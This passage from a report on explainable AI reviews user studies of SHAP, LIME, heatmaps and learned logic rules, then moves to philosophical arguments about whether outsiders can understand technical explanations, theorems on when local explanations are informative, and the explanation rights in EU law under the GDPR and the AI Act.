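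The figure is almost certainly too low. Their list of phrases leaves out "user study", which is probably the most common name for such a test, and the filter would also miss papers that mention participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five had evaluated its method with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. For prominent work, one in five is probably closer to the truth, which is still low for a field that exists to make machines understandable.

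The tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, participants judged little more than whether they found the output explainable.

*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 79 studies that tested explanations on users. In 33 of them the participants were members of the public or other non-experts, in 29 they were experts in a field such as radiology or fraud detection, and in 17 they were a mix of technical and non-technical people. People from outside AI take part in this research, but the explanations they are shown are mostly technical. SHAP appeared in 33 of the studies and LIME in 30, while decision trees appeared in only six. Most of the explanations were charts or pictures, and only one study reported including people with impaired sight.

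### Data scientists and SHAP charts

Even trained people may misread importance scores. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from American census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so a person can plot and read each curve.

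Kaur and colleagues had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as some software does when values are missing. The model then treated 38-year-olds as unusually likely to be well paid. One participant saw the spike at 38 and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Four of the 11 participants noticed this problem, and only one noticed that the data used three different names for federal employees. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

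Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated the explanations as no less reasonable. Across all groups, participants generally considered the model ready for use, and only 18.3% gave it a low rating.

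People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, with more confidence and less effort. This fits Rudin's advice to build readable models, though imperfectly, because the SHAP charts explained a different model of similar accuracy. The accuracy questions also tested basic chart reading, such as identifying the third-ranked feature, rather than predicting what the model would do with a new person.

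### Numbers and words for the same robot

Kaur and colleagues studied only insiders. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in the text beside them:

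- One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language.
- One announced each move, as in "I will move right", without a reason.
- One displayed Q-values, which are the control program's estimates of how good each possible action is. The numbers had no labels.

Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot and their willingness to give it a second chance. Overall, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as high for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves, and 2.7 times as high for the one that announced its moves as for the one with numbers. The groups differed over the two less popular robots. The students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about 2.2 times the untrained group's, while their odds of ranking the robot that announced its moves higher were about half the untrained group's.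 The students also judged the robot with numbers more intelligent than the one that announced its moves.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and that the trained group was more prone to it. The students had already taken an exam on this kind of algorithm, and their training seems to have given them a reason to trust the numbers. But even a student who recognised the Q-values could not have used them to work out what the robot preferred, because nothing on the screen linked a number to an action.

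Both groups ranked the written reasons above the Q-values for understandability, even though the Q-values determined the robots' moves and a separate neural network wrote the reasons to resemble what a person might say in the robot's place. Nobody had to predict a move, so the rankings measure impressions rather than understanding.

The same limit applies to *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), in which 10 novices and 10 experts tried SHAP and two other tools. Sixteen of the 20 completed the SHAP task. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher than experts did (p = 0.082) and reported more trust in the system, while experts complained of missing detail. Since the questionnaires asked about satisfaction and trust, the novices may have given higher ratings because they understood more, or because they knew too little to see what was missing.

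### Heatmaps and prediction

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested heatmaps, which might suit outsiders better because they have no numbers to misread. In its online experiment, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice some of the image features that the network was sensitive to. The maps gave very limited help in predicting the network's output for new images, which is the stricter test. Kim and colleagues likewise found that crowd workers could not reliably tell from heatmaps what a network relied on.

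People nevertheless have clear preferences among heatmaps. Stefanowski describes a survey from Zofia Frackowiak's master's thesis in which 148 people looked at photographs of well-known animals, each with up to six maps, and chose up to two as the best. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes, received 1,045 points. ACE, which searches for recurring concepts, received 763, and RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, received 643. People who had used XAI methods before favoured ProtoPNet more strongly, while people without that experience preferred ACE.

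The respondents had also said which body parts matter for recognising each animal. Some of these answers, such as the trunk for elephants and the stripes for tigers, correlated strongly with the maps they chose. They seem to have preferred maps that highlighted what they would have looked for themselves. If a network recognised elephants by the savannah behind them, these respondents would probably give a low rating to a map that showed this.

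### Satisfaction without learning

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, aimed to show that ratings can fail to distinguish a good explanation from an empty one. They had online workers solve chess puzzles based on two tactics, forks and pins. When someone chose a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. One group received no explanation, another received an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third received an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All the groups then solved test puzzles without help.

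| Explanation | People in the test, after exclusions | Mean practice score | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The score is 1/√(moves × seconds), so someone who solves a puzzle in the minimum of two moves gets 0.129 for taking 30 seconds and 0.102 for taking 48. In the test, the group given informative explanations scored significantly higher than the group given empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than the group given none. During practice, the group given empty explanations had significantly outscored the group given none, so empty explanations had appeared to work.

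None of this showed up in the ratings, where the three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the program or the explanatory power they saw in it. Shymanski and colleagues had expected any explanation to please people more than none. They suspect that their interface annoyed participants by blurring the board whenever a message appeared.

The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study tests the evaluation method, not an XAI technique. It still weakens evidence based only on ratings, including the gains in perceived understanding that Truss and colleagues measured.

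### Inductive logic programming

The longest series of trials that measured performance used symbolic explanations. They come from inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces a logic program instead of a set of weights. The learner receives positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge B, which is a set of facts and definitions it may use. It searches for a set of rules H such that

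B and H together imply every positive example

B and H together imply no negative example

For the loan network, the positive examples would be the three approved applicants and the negative ones the five refused. The background knowledge would list who has income, a clean payment record and savings. One solution is:

approve(X) if income(X) and clean(X)

approve(X) if income(X) and savings(X)

Some ILP systems can also invent a concept. They might define p1(X) as "clean(X) or savings(X)" and shorten the rule to "income(X) and p1(X)". A person would probably call p1 something like "reliable", but that word doesn't appear in the program.

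In the trials below, the ILP program was itself the learned model, so the trials did not test explanations of a neural network. An analyst could train an ILP program on a network's decisions, but the program would then be a surrogate and, like any surrogate, might not match the network faithfully.

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first trial in which learned rules met Michie's ultra-strong criterion. Participants could not work out a relational concept from examples alone, but they applied it correctly once given the definition an ILP system had learned. In a companion experiment, people understood programs less well when these contained invented concepts without meaningful names. Renaming "parent" to "p1" doesn't change a program's logic, so a rule's readability depends on more than its logical form.

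### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues studied strategy rather than classification. In three trials, they used learned rules to teach noughts and crosses to undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. The explanations had no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues think that the adults knew the game too well to improve much and that the pupils received more information than they could absorb.

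Ai and colleagues then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource, and these winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses. They selected 58 of 90 online workers, all with middling first scores, and divided them at random into two groups of 29. Both groups saw the correct answers to nine training positions, and one group also saw words and pictures based on the learned rules.

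Those rules use the idea of a pair, which means two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

| Position | Learned rule in words | Result for the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | No better than the other group |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none | Better than the other group (p = 0.028) |
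| Win in three moves | Make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that after your opponent's reply you have no pair but can win in two | Worse than before the training (p = 0.005) |

The evidence of harm is weaker than it looks from the small p-value. The explanatory effect compares people who had an explanation with people who did not, but as Ai and colleagues word the result, p = 0.005 refers to a fall in one group's own score. The two groups had started level on these positions, and Ai and colleagues conclude that the explained group ended up worse than the unaided one. However, a fall within one group could also come from fatigue. Each test had only five positions of each kind, and selecting middling performers left out about a third of the workers.

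Ai and colleagues also asked a separate selection of 30 workers to describe their strategies. For two-move wins, 2 of the 37 answers from people who had seen explanations stated the rule correctly, compared with 1 of the 33 answers from people who had not. Nobody stated the rule correctly for three-move wins. The questions focused on moves people had got wrong or hesitated over, which would lower both counts. Still, an explanation may improve people's moves without helping them explain those moves to others.

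### The cognitive window

To account for these results, Ai and colleagues proposed a cognitive window, which is a pair of conditions that a learned rule must meet if it is to help people. The first limits how complicated the rule can be. They picture a learner as searching through all the rules of a given length, and count these as

m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

where m is the number of templates a clause can follow, p the number of basic concepts, j the largest number of conditions in a clause and n the number of clauses. In the Island Game m was 4, and p and j were both 2. Two clauses then give 1,024 possible rules, four give about a million and seven give about 34 billion. Judging by the written answers, the online workers could manage about two clauses, and a small group of students at the University of Bamberg about four. The rule for three-move wins needs seven. If a rule exceeds the group's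 limit, Ai and colleagues predict that people will learn only part of it and do worse than if they had been left alone.

The second condition is that applying the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem without it. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a person would have to process. The rule for one-move wins doesn't meet this condition, because any player already looks for a winning move. The rule for two-move wins does, since counting pairs is easier than imagining each of the opponent's replies.

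The general idea is sensible, and it would explain why a short lending rule helps a loan officer and a list with forty exceptions does not. The numerical limits are less reliable, because Ai and colleagues estimated them from written answers in the same experiment they are supposed to explain. The window has therefore only been fitted, after the fact, to results from one game. Ai and colleagues call the window a conjecture and say that their results are preliminary and come from a narrow domain.

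If long rules overwhelm people, teaching the rules in parts might work better. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight with a balance scale. The efficient method, merge sort, repeatedly combines two rows that are already in order. People who learned to merge rows before they learned to sort did better than those who learned in the reverse order, and some rediscovered the strategy of splitting a problem into parts. Explanations from learned rules also helped them adapt their strategies.

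### Language models as teachers

In the Island Game and sorting trials, experts had put the logic into words by hand. In a trial first posted in September 2025, Ai and colleagues used language models instead. An ILP system learned programs for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Two coding models described the programs in English, a reasoning model combined the descriptions, and other models scored the results. Researchers then checked the top-scoring quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons, rejecting some high-scoring ones that contained errors.

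The lessons taught people to choose the test that gives the most information about where the fault is. If six components might be faulty, a test that separates them into three and three gives one bit of information, and one that separates them into one and five gives only 0.65. Participants' scores depended on how close their chosen test came to the best one. After the lessons, they faced five new circuits, five systems of water pipes with a blockage, and five searches for a number in an ordered list, all of which require the same strategy.

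Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who were very slow. Of the remaining 144, 40 had no explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by experts. In the planned analysis, the groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

Ai and colleagues then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who had done best on the first trial, those who read the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who read none (d = 1.08, p = 0.046), and nearly as far above those who read the language models' explanations (d = 0.97, p = 0.038). Those who read the language models' explanations did no better than those who read none.

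These effects are large, but they come from small groups, averaging fewer than 20 people each, that Ai and colleagues had not planned to compare. The further subgroups are less convincing. On lists, the experts' text helped people with high first scores who read slowly. On pipes, it seemed to help those with high first scores who read quickly, and only on the difficult items. Splitting the results of 144 people by first score, reading time and item difficulty creates many chances to find a difference. The result for circuits is worth repeating in a new trial. Until then, the main finding is that nobody's explanations measurably helped.

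The AI judges had been much more favourable, rating the pipeline's explanations above those from simply prompting a reasoning model. They also rated them above the handmade explanations from the Island Game and sorting trials, which had helped real people but which the judges faulted for lacking context and depth. The judges' instructions rewarded detail and creativity and penalised overly technical writing, but not length as such. Ai and colleagues conclude that AI ratings do not predict human learning. The comparison is not quite direct, because the judges used the short expert texts from the 2025 trial as model answers and did not score them. The models also date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better lessons. But a developer who tunes explanations to raise an AI judge's ratings could easily make them longer without making them more useful.

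### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Researchers can also pass on what a machine has learned without a symbolic explanation. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that human players do not already have. They represented each idea as a direction in the network's activations, much as TCAV does, and kept the ideas that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples.

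They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas. The grandmasters first chose moves on their own, next studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions based on the same ideas. Nobody gave them a rule or a name for any idea. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often at the end than at the beginning.

The study is weak evidence because it tested only four people and had no control group. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from learning to expect strange moves. Still, the grandmasters were outsiders in this report's sense, since they needed expertise in chess but none in the mathematics of networks. The researchers found the ideas with a technical method but showed the grandmasters only chess positions, and the explanation depended on the grandmasters' lifelong study of chess. A beginner shown the same positions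 would probably have learned nothing, and even the grandmasters may have formed ideas that differ from AlphaZero's.

### Direct comparisons

Few trials give people a technical and a symbolic explanation of the same model. Ehsan and colleagues' study of robots came close, but the reasons given in words were not rules, and the study did not test participants' skill. Two other experiments compared LIME's importance scores with the if-then rules of Anchors. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Anchors in 2018, they reported that its rules let people predict a model's behaviour more precisely and with less effort than linear explanations did.

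In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model's outputs on tabular data, while Anchors did not clearly help. As with the chess puzzles, people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones were useful.

These two experiments probably got different results partly because they handled cases outside a rule differently. Ribeiro and colleagues let participants answer "I don't know", which suits a rule that is precise where it applies and gives no guidance elsewhere. Hase and Bansal required a prediction every time. With the rule "if steady income and no missed payments, approve", a loan officer can be certain about two of the eight possible applicants and has to guess about the other six. With the same understanding of the network, she would score very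 well in the first kind of test and only moderately well in the second.

Both experiments used students with some technical training. In the trials described here, researchers never compared SHAP charts with complete rules by giving each to half of a group of laypeople and asking everyone to predict the same network's outputs.

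## Does a correct technical explanation leave outsiders without understanding?

The trials so far don't settle whether outsiders learn more from rules than from scores, so much of the case for rules rests on argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a decision is to be able to predict it, check it or contest it.
2. Technical outputs, such as gradients and Shapley values, state facts about mathematical objects.
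3. To draw conclusions from those facts, a reader has to know the definitions of the objects.
4. Outsiders don't know the definitions, so the output alone gives them no understanding.
5. Symbolic explanations use words and inferences that outsiders already have.
6. Developers should therefore give outsiders symbolic explanations.

The argument grants that the technical output is correct. If it applied only to faulty charts, the remedy would be better charts.

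### Understanding as an ability

Some philosophers support Premise 1. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, argues that people understand a machine learning system to the extent that they can use it successfully, and would rather call the field "understandable AI". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls a system explainable when it comes with an explanation that enables the people concerned to understand why it made a decision. For him, the people affected by the decision matter most, so a chart that helps only the developers is not enough.

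Premise 1 is problematic because it joins predicting, checking and contesting with "or", although they require different information. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show that an applicant missed payments. She can contest the refusal as soon as she sees that field, without knowing the rule, but she would need the rule to predict the decision on her brother's application.

Someone who can do all three may still not know whether the rule is fair. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates facts about what influenced an outcome from reasons why the standard is just, ways to have the outcome corrected, and the names of those who approved and supervise the decision. A person can have one of these without the others. An applicant can't learn from a Shapley value or the rule "I and (P or S)" why savings should make up for missed payments.

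### Facts about a function

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, defends a claim very close to premise 2. Most philosophers who write about XAI borrow theories of how science explains physical events by their causes. Buijsman objects that a trained model is a mathematical function. The same model can run on any suitable computer, and a faulty chip could spoil one run without changing the model. XAI therefore explains a mathematical object, which strictly speaking has no causes inside it.

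He still thinks we can say what would have happened if the input had been different, and running the model on that input is usually the easiest way to find out. On this view, an explanation shows a pattern in how one thing depends on another, including how a model depends on its training. One of his examples is a face recognition system that was much less accurate for people with darker skin because most of the faces in its training data were light-skinned. Adding more varied faces reduced the gap.

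Anyone can follow that explanation, although it is about how a mathematical function came about. The lending rule is also a fact about the function that the loan network computes. So premise 2 is true of symbolic explanations as well as technical ones, and the difference between them must come from premises 3 to 5.

The approved applicant (1,1,1) illustrates premise 3. The applicant's income scored 0 by the plain gradient, 1/2 by integrated gradients from (0,0,0), and 2/3 or 11/24 by Shapley values, depending on how the analyst filled in missing inputs. All four numbers are correct, but a loan officer who doesn't know that a gradient describes only tiny changes will probably conclude from the 0 that income made no difference.

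Someone who knows how Shapley values are defined can also learn a lot from them. Suppose an engineer and a loan officer know only that a bank applies some yes/no rule to the three inputs and that it approved (1,1,1). The rule could approve or reject each of the other seven possible applicants, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules. Both then see the Shapley values (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), computed with missing inputs set to zero. The engineer works through the formula and finds that only six of the 128 rules produce these scores. If she also knows that a good answer never hurts an applicant, only two remain, the loan network's rule and the second bank's rule, which also approves (1,0,0) and (0,1,1).

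The loan officer can't work through the formula, so he still has 128 candidates and perhaps a hunch that income matters most. If he instead reads "Steady income and a clean record were enough, whatever the savings," he can eliminate every rule that refuses (1,1,0), which leaves 64. The scores contain much more information than the sentence, but only the engineer can extract it. This supports premise 4, but it also means that replacing the scores with the sentence, as step 6 recommends, would deprive the engineer of information.

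### Relying on someone who understands

The engineer could tell the loan officer which two rules are left, and he would understand nearly as much as she does. Her translation doesn't refute premise 4, because that premise concerns "the output alone", but it does offer an alternative to step 6.

Translation can fail, however. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) places the problem at the point where engineers hand their results to the people who will use them. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The road-safety manager or doctor who receives it wants to know why one variable outranks another, what would happen after a feasible intervention, and whether the data can be trusted. If nobody answers, people misread even a sound model. The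 paper proposes using a language model as the translator, which would help with the wording but would bring the faithfulness problems described in "Explanations written by language models". Human translators also need to be competent, and many of the data scientists who studied SHAP charts in the trials missed faults that were visible in them.

A more radical reply is that outsiders don't need to understand. People take medicines without knowing any chemistry, and this is reasonable as long as somebody competent has tested the drug and is held responsible if it does harm. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that qualified experts test an AI system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and then certify the system, instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance,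 which depends on consistent performance and outputs that people can verify.

Relying on an expert is not the same as understanding. The patient may be sensible to take the medicine, but by premise 1 she doesn't understand it, because she can't predict its effects or check the trial. Still, a refused applicant may care more about getting a wrong decision reversed than about understanding it. An expert can get it reversed for her if the expert has access to the model, works for someone other than the bank, and has to answer for mistakes. Certifying the model is no substitute for such an expert, since a model that is right 97% of the time can pass every test and still have refused her wrongly.

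People who rely on experts especially need to know who approved a decision and who supervises it. If a bank gives them neither an explanation nor anyone to hold responsible, it is asking them to accept its decision on faith alone.

### Words that outsiders already have

Premise 5 fails for many real symbolic explanations. Their terms may be unfamiliar, like the "Gabor texture" that concept induction found in an agricultural network, or meaningless, like an invented concept called p1. An explanation may also be too long, like a decision tree with 155 questions, or it may describe the model incorrectly. A wrong rule in plain English is worse than a chart the reader can't follow, because the reader will act on the rule. If a neural network supplies the concepts, the grounding problem remains.

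People can still draw the wrong inference from an explanation in familiar words. A rule like "income and either savings or a clean record" is short, but in the trials of learned rules, people sometimes did no better with a rule than without one.

The argument holds for fewer explanations than step 6 implies. A reader should get an explanation rather than a table of scores if the explanation is short, faithful and about facts she can check. Such an explanation exists for the loan network but may not exist for a large model, in which case the bank has to choose between offering an approximation, relying on an expert and using a simpler model.

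### Can an approximation give understanding?

Páez argues against applying Carl Hempel's classic, strict account of scientific explanation to AI. In this account, an explanation deduces an event from general laws and particular facts, all of which must be true. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher had argued that the account works for neural networks, because the output can be deduced from a list of every weight and the whole input, however long that list is.

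The deduction for the loan network takes one line of arithmetic, and every step is true. But a loan officer who can follow it for the applicant (1,1,1) will still not know which other applicants get a loan.

Páez has several objections to Erasmus and colleagues. One is that a list of weights is too particular to count as a law, since it describes a single custom-made object. Another is that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many settings would perform equally well. The second objection seems mistaken. Although the training data don't determine the weights, a bank that owns a network can open the file and read them. The better reason to reject the deduction is that it doesn't enable anyone to do anything new.

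He concludes that explanations of AI need not be strictly true. A simple stand-in model always misrepresents the original to some degree, but it can be "true enough" for a person to use the system well. Fleisher makes a similar case in reply to what he calls the rationalization objection, that LIME and similar methods offer mere rationalizations because they compute something different from the original model and sometimes disagree with it. He responds that scientists learn from idealised models that misrepresent their subject, and that people can learn from a stand-in for a neural network in the same way, even if it doesn't match the network perfectly or use a similar algorithm.

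The comparison with science is a persuasive answer to the claim that approximations can never help, but it works best for insiders. A physicist who ignores friction knows that she has ignored it and roughly when that will matter, while the reader of a LIME chart usually doesn't know what the linear model left out.

Whether an approximation is "true enough" also depends on its purpose. The bank manager's rule, "any two of the three", is wrong only about people like (0,1,1). If one customer in two hundred is like that, the rule is good enough for planning next year's lending. But if one of those customers were told the rule, she would conclude that she should have been approved. The rule is false in her case, and Rudin's complaint that readers can't tell which cases an explanation gets wrong applies to her. So an approximation can give a manager or a regulator real understanding of how a model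 usually behaves, but it is a poor basis for telling someone why the model refused her.

### The theorem on informative explanations

The theorems in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) limit what an expert can learn from even a correct explanation. According to the abstract published by NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, most widely used post hoc explanations are informative only if the function is already simple. The abstract also questions their use for complex models in a legal context.

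Günther and colleagues start with what the reader knows in advance, which they represent as a class F of functions that the model might be. For the engineer, F contained all yes/no rules on three inputs. Learning the model's output for a case x₀ narrows the class, and an explanation E may narrow it further:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

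In the engineer's example, F_predict had 128 members and F_explain had six. An explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample S of other cases, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of outputs on S:

Pr( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

This standard is easy to meet, since ruling out one pattern is enough. The theorems assume that the data are tables of numbers in which every combination of values could occur, and that the explanation was computed exactly.

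The gradient reported for our applicant is compatible with every possible set of outputs for any finite list of other applicants. We can take any function that gives the right output for our applicant and, without changing that output, bend the function nearby until it has the reported slope there. If the bent region is small enough to exclude everyone on the list, their outputs don't change.

SHAP can also be defeated, even though it averages over many cases. Its scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If she earns 2,431.07 a month, almost nobody on the list will earn exactly the same. A decision tree with enough questions can then use tiny regions to give everyone on the list any output we like without changing her scores. A tree that asks at most three questions in a row can't do this, because it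 has at most eight end points, and once the listed applicants have used them up, none are left for adjusting the scores.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions whose slopes are limited and can't change abruptly |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Rule that holds in most of the cases it covers | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
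| Rule that holds in every case it covers | | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | | trees of any depth, continuous functions |

For the complex classes, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative. Even for a simple function on a grid, SHAP can be uninformative if two inputs are always equal in the real data, because its scores also depend on combinations of input values that never occur.

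The title of von Luxburg's talk says that informative explanations exist only for simple functions, which is more than the theorems prove. The two exceptions in the table are informative because each guarantees the output over a whole region. For instance, everyone closer to the applicant than the nearest counterfactual gets the same decision as she did. But Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches for a close counterfactual without proving it is the closest, so this exception seldom applies at present.

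The result for rules is also odd, because it excludes only certainty. Suppose the bank says, truthfully, that it approves 99% of people with a steady income and a clean record. Under the theorem, this counts as uninformative for deep trees, because the listed applicants might all belong to the other 1%. But a loan officer who predicts approval for such people will usually be right. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work, and they say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or fixing code. Demanding certainty is more reasonable in a courtroom, because the person on trial may belong to the 1%.

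The theorems limit both camps, and they damage the technical one more than the original argument did. In Premise 4, the problem is the outsider's ignorance, but if the model is complex, an insider can't conclude anything with certainty about other cases from its SHAP scores either. As Günther and colleagues put it, missing information cannot be "fixed" by the way an explanation is presented, so a translator can't supply it. An insider does have one advantage: she may know that the model is simple. That knowledge belongs to F, and it can make useless scores useful, as it did when the engineer went from six rules to two. A bank that publishes scores should therefore also publish what it knows about the model's complexity or stability. Von Luxburg's abstract suggests going further and attaching concrete, valid interpretations to explanations.

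Symbolic explanations can also fail. A rule with a few exceptions fails in the same way as SHAP, however readable it is. A reason that a solver has proved sufficient passes if it covers a range, such as "income above 2,000". If it fixes income at exactly 2,431.07, it applies to almost nobody else and should fail too. The theorems concern explanations of single decisions, so they do not cover a complete rule list that matches the model everywhere. They do not cover images or text either. The dividing line is between guarantees and approximations, and both technical and symbolic methods can produce either.

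### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An introductory recital also mentions a right to obtain an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), academics argued for six years about whether this wording created a right to explanation.

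The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score and other information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did little to explain the refusal.

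A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what information the firm had to give her. This included the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data counted as the same. He also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the rest.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The right's main purpose is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which is close to premise 1. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate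 to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

The Court accepts much of the argument against technical outputs. If the loan network refused the applicant with inputs (1,0,0), the bank could not satisfy the Court by sending her the two ReLU formulas. "You have a steady income, but you also needed savings or a clean payment record" would probably be enough, and a counterfactual might be too. But the Court doesn't favour symbolic explanations as such. A tree with 155 questions describes every step in ordinary words, but it would presumably fail for the same reason as the formulas.

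It also weakens a common complaint, made in 2017 and repeated in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), that legal rights to explanation are weak because they don't require explanations to be faithful to the model. An explanation of the principles actually applied has to be faithful in at least one sense. The paper also claims that post hoc explanations can never support a real challenge, because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind an output. That is a fair criticism of LIME, but a reason that a solver has proved sufficient does have a formal relationship to the model.

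When a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. So the law also uses accountable intermediaries, but the person still has a right to an intelligible explanation.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a second right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system from most of the categories in Annex III, which include credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements" of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions,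 Article 86 also applies if a loan officer makes the final decision with the system's help. It doesn't name any explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods against the Act and rates LIME and SHAP highly for faithfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the theorems. It also warns that a high rank doesn't guarantee compliance.

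It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Union adopted in July, left it unchanged but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect before then, although a lawyer could argue that being listed in the annex is enough. Systems already on the market by that date seem to be exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, while those meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A bank that keeps its present credit model unchanged might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Its customers would still have their rights under the GDPR, including the one CK won in a case about a €10 phone contract.
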